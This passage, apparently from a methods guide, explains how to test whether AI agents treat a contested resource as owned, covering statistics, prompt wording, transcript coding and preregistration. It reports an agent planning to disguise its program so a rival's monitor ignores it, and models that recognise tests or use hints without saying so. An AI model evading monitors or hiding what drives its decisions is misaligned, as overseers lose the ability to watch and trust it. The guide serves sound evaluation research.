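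In half of the runs, the tested agent needs the tessel for a job. If it is the holder, it is halfway through the job and will lose its work if it loses the tessel. If it is the newcomer, it has not started and can wait without losing anything. In the other half, its job does not involve the tessel. In every run, whichever agent has the tessel at the end gets the same small bonus, so both agents always have some reason to want it.

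Both agents secretly offer some of their points, and the higher bidder pays its offer and gets the tessel. The script draws its offers from the same range in every condition. A holder can't rely on inaction to keep the tessel, because it will usually lose the tessel if it offers nothing. The tester runs each of the four conditions 100 times and counts how often the tested agent ends up with the tessel.

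| | As holder | As newcomer | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the tessel | 78 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 26 (13 to 39) |
| Does not need it | 55 of 100 | 51 of 100 | 4 (−10 to 18) |

The interval gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. It depends on the standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if the tester repeated the experiment. For the top row, the standard error is

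√(0.78 × 0.22 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is about 13 points.

An agent that regards the tessel as its own should defend it whether or not it needs the tessel for a task, while an agent protecting a goal should defend it only in the top row. The tester has to compare the two gaps directly, because they could be the same size even though one interval includes zero and the other doesn't. The gaps differ by 22 points, with an interval of about 3 to 41, which favours goal protection.

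The result doesn't exclude an owner advantage, since a true gap of 15 points in the bottom row would also fit the data. To claim there is no advantage, the tester should decide beforehand how large a gap would be negligible, say 10 points, and show that the data rule out anything larger. Chen does this in the group experiment, with a limit of one point in ten.

The sample is also rather small. If the true difference between the gaps were 22 points, the test would detect it only about 63 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 150 independent runs per condition.

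If the gap had instead been 26 points in both rows, need could not explain it. But the agent would have shown only that it defends what it holds more strongly, which is level 2 of the six-level scale. The tester would then have to vary how the holder got the tessel, for example by gift or theft.

### When runs resemble each other

These calculations assume that the 100 runs in each condition are independent. Suppose that the tester wrote ten wordings of the prompt for each condition and ran each wording ten times. Runs that share a wording tend to turn out alike, so each additional one adds less information. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by

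1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per wording and ρ is the correlation between runs with the same wording. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the variance grows 3.7 times and the intervals become about 1.9 times as wide. The 100 runs are then worth about 27 independent ones.

The interval for the gap with need widens from 13–39 to about 2–50. The interval for the difference between the gaps now runs from about −14 to 58, which includes zero. The data therefore no longer clearly favour goal protection, even though the agent did the same things.

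Even these intervals are too narrow, because each condition has only ten wordings. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for corrections of this kind. Allowing for the small number of wordings widens the first interval to about 0 to 52.

A correlation of 0.3 is not unusually high. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated answers to the same programming problems. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, reports that its intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow because its 8,830 answers came from only 350 prompts.

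Extra runs hardly help if the wordings stay the same. With ten wordings, even 1,000 runs per condition instead of 100 would give only about as much information as 33 independent runs. The tester would do better to write 100 wordings and run each once.

The tester can also use the same wordings in all four conditions, so that any effect a wording has equally on holders and newcomers cancels out. *Who Gets Named* (2026) warns that in such designs the correction above goes in the wrong direction. The tester can calculate a separate gap for each wording and analyse those gaps, or repeatedly resample whole wordings, as the software library described in *evalci* (2026) does. When several tested agents interact, the unit of analysis should be the group, since its members share a history.

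### Wording, resources and opponents

A neutral prompt describes the situation without suggesting what to do. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations with language-model agents, counts an instruction as steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. By this rule, "protect your tessel" is steering, but "The tessel lets one agent at a time use the machine" is necessary for the simulation to run.

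Steering can have a large effect. In one simulation of how false news spreads, the prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. When the auditors removed this instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent. Models acting as judges found steering in about half of the prompts, but they agreed only moderately with human judges.

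Even neutral rewording can change a result. In Chen's experiment, the shared history made GPT-4.1-mini favour its own group by an extra 3.8 points out of ten, but the effect disappeared when Chen rewrote the same prompt in plain prose. In the nine stronger models, the effect remained after every rewording.

Unfamiliar resources make a test harder to recognise. In the PIMMUR audit, six recent models guessed from the prompts what each simulation was about. They were right 65 per cent of the time overall, and more than 90 per cent of the time for common-pool resources and games about dividing money, which are among the most common settings for studying how agents share. A new name such as "tessel" only partly disguises a test, because a model may still recognise its structure. The tester should show the finished prompt to several models and rewrite it if they guess the purpose.

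It matters which models are paired because copies of one model tend to make the same choices, as in the shared coding projects. Two copies that settle a dispute quickly may have made the same guess about how it should end, without either accepting that the other has a right to the resource. Pairing different models reduces this problem, but one model can be stronger than the other, so each should play both holder and newcomer.

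### Coding transcripts and registering the plan

A program can record who ends up with the tessel, but somebody has to read the transcripts to find out what reasons the agents gave. The readers should not know which condition a transcript comes from, and at least two should read the same sample. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

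In the PIMMUR audit, AI models and people classified papers as relevant or irrelevant. They agreed on 97 per cent of the papers, compared with 67 per cent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.91. This is high agreement, but reasons for keeping a resource are harder to classify than papers are.

Asking one AI judge the same question many times is a poor substitute for a second reader, because the model mostly repeats its own mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found on one benchmark that ten ratings by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

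Before the first run, the tester should publish the main measure, the number of runs and wordings, and the result that each explanation predicts. Otherwise the tester could make twenty comparisons and report only the one that worked. Even if no real effects exist, on average one comparison in twenty will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The tester can still change a registered plan, but readers can see what changed. The PIMMUR auditors registered their plan in June 2026 and later listed five changes with reasons, including replacing a database that could not run their search.

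### Reasoning and internal states

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning can suggest explanations that the outcome alone does not. "I was here first" suggests that the agent is claiming the resource, while "I can't finish without it" suggests that it needs the resource to reach a goal. In the backend experiment, an Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. The plan was strategic but included no claim to the backend.

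Written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced a decision. Summerfield and colleagues discuss experiments in which models used a hint to answer a question without mentioning the hint. Similarly, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes models that recognise a test and act on that knowledge without writing it down. A better experiment is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. If a tester deletes "I was here first" and the agent then gives up the tessel, the sentence probably influenced its decision.

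Researchers with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can also check whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. A tester could run the tessel experiment with and without such an adjustment and compare the results.

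The same method might help test for a concept of ownership. A tester could look for activations that track who owns a thing even when someone else is holding it, then alter those activations. If the agent then asks a different agent for permission, it was using that information to decide. If nothing changes, the model may represent ownership without acting on it. This test requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can run it mainly on models whose weights are public.

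### A checklist for published claims

1. How often did the behaviour occur, and in how many attempts? A striking transcript shows only that it can happen.
2. Who created the conflict? If the prompt assigned incompatible goals, would any obedient agent have fought?
3. Did the agent ever hold the resource without needing it?
4. Did guarding the resource, or leaving it alone, cost the agent anything?
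5. Does the same model judge the dispute differently as holder, newcomer and outsider?
6. Did the researchers check whether the model recognised the experiment?
7. How many separate wordings, groups and models lie behind the number of runs?
8. If the claim is that agents have no sense of ownership, how large an effect could the study have missed?
9. Did the researchers choose the main measure before they saw the results?
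10. Does the conclusion go further than the actions? "The agent kept the file in 78 of 100 runs" is a finding, while "the agent believed the file was its own" needs evidence against each of the five explanations.
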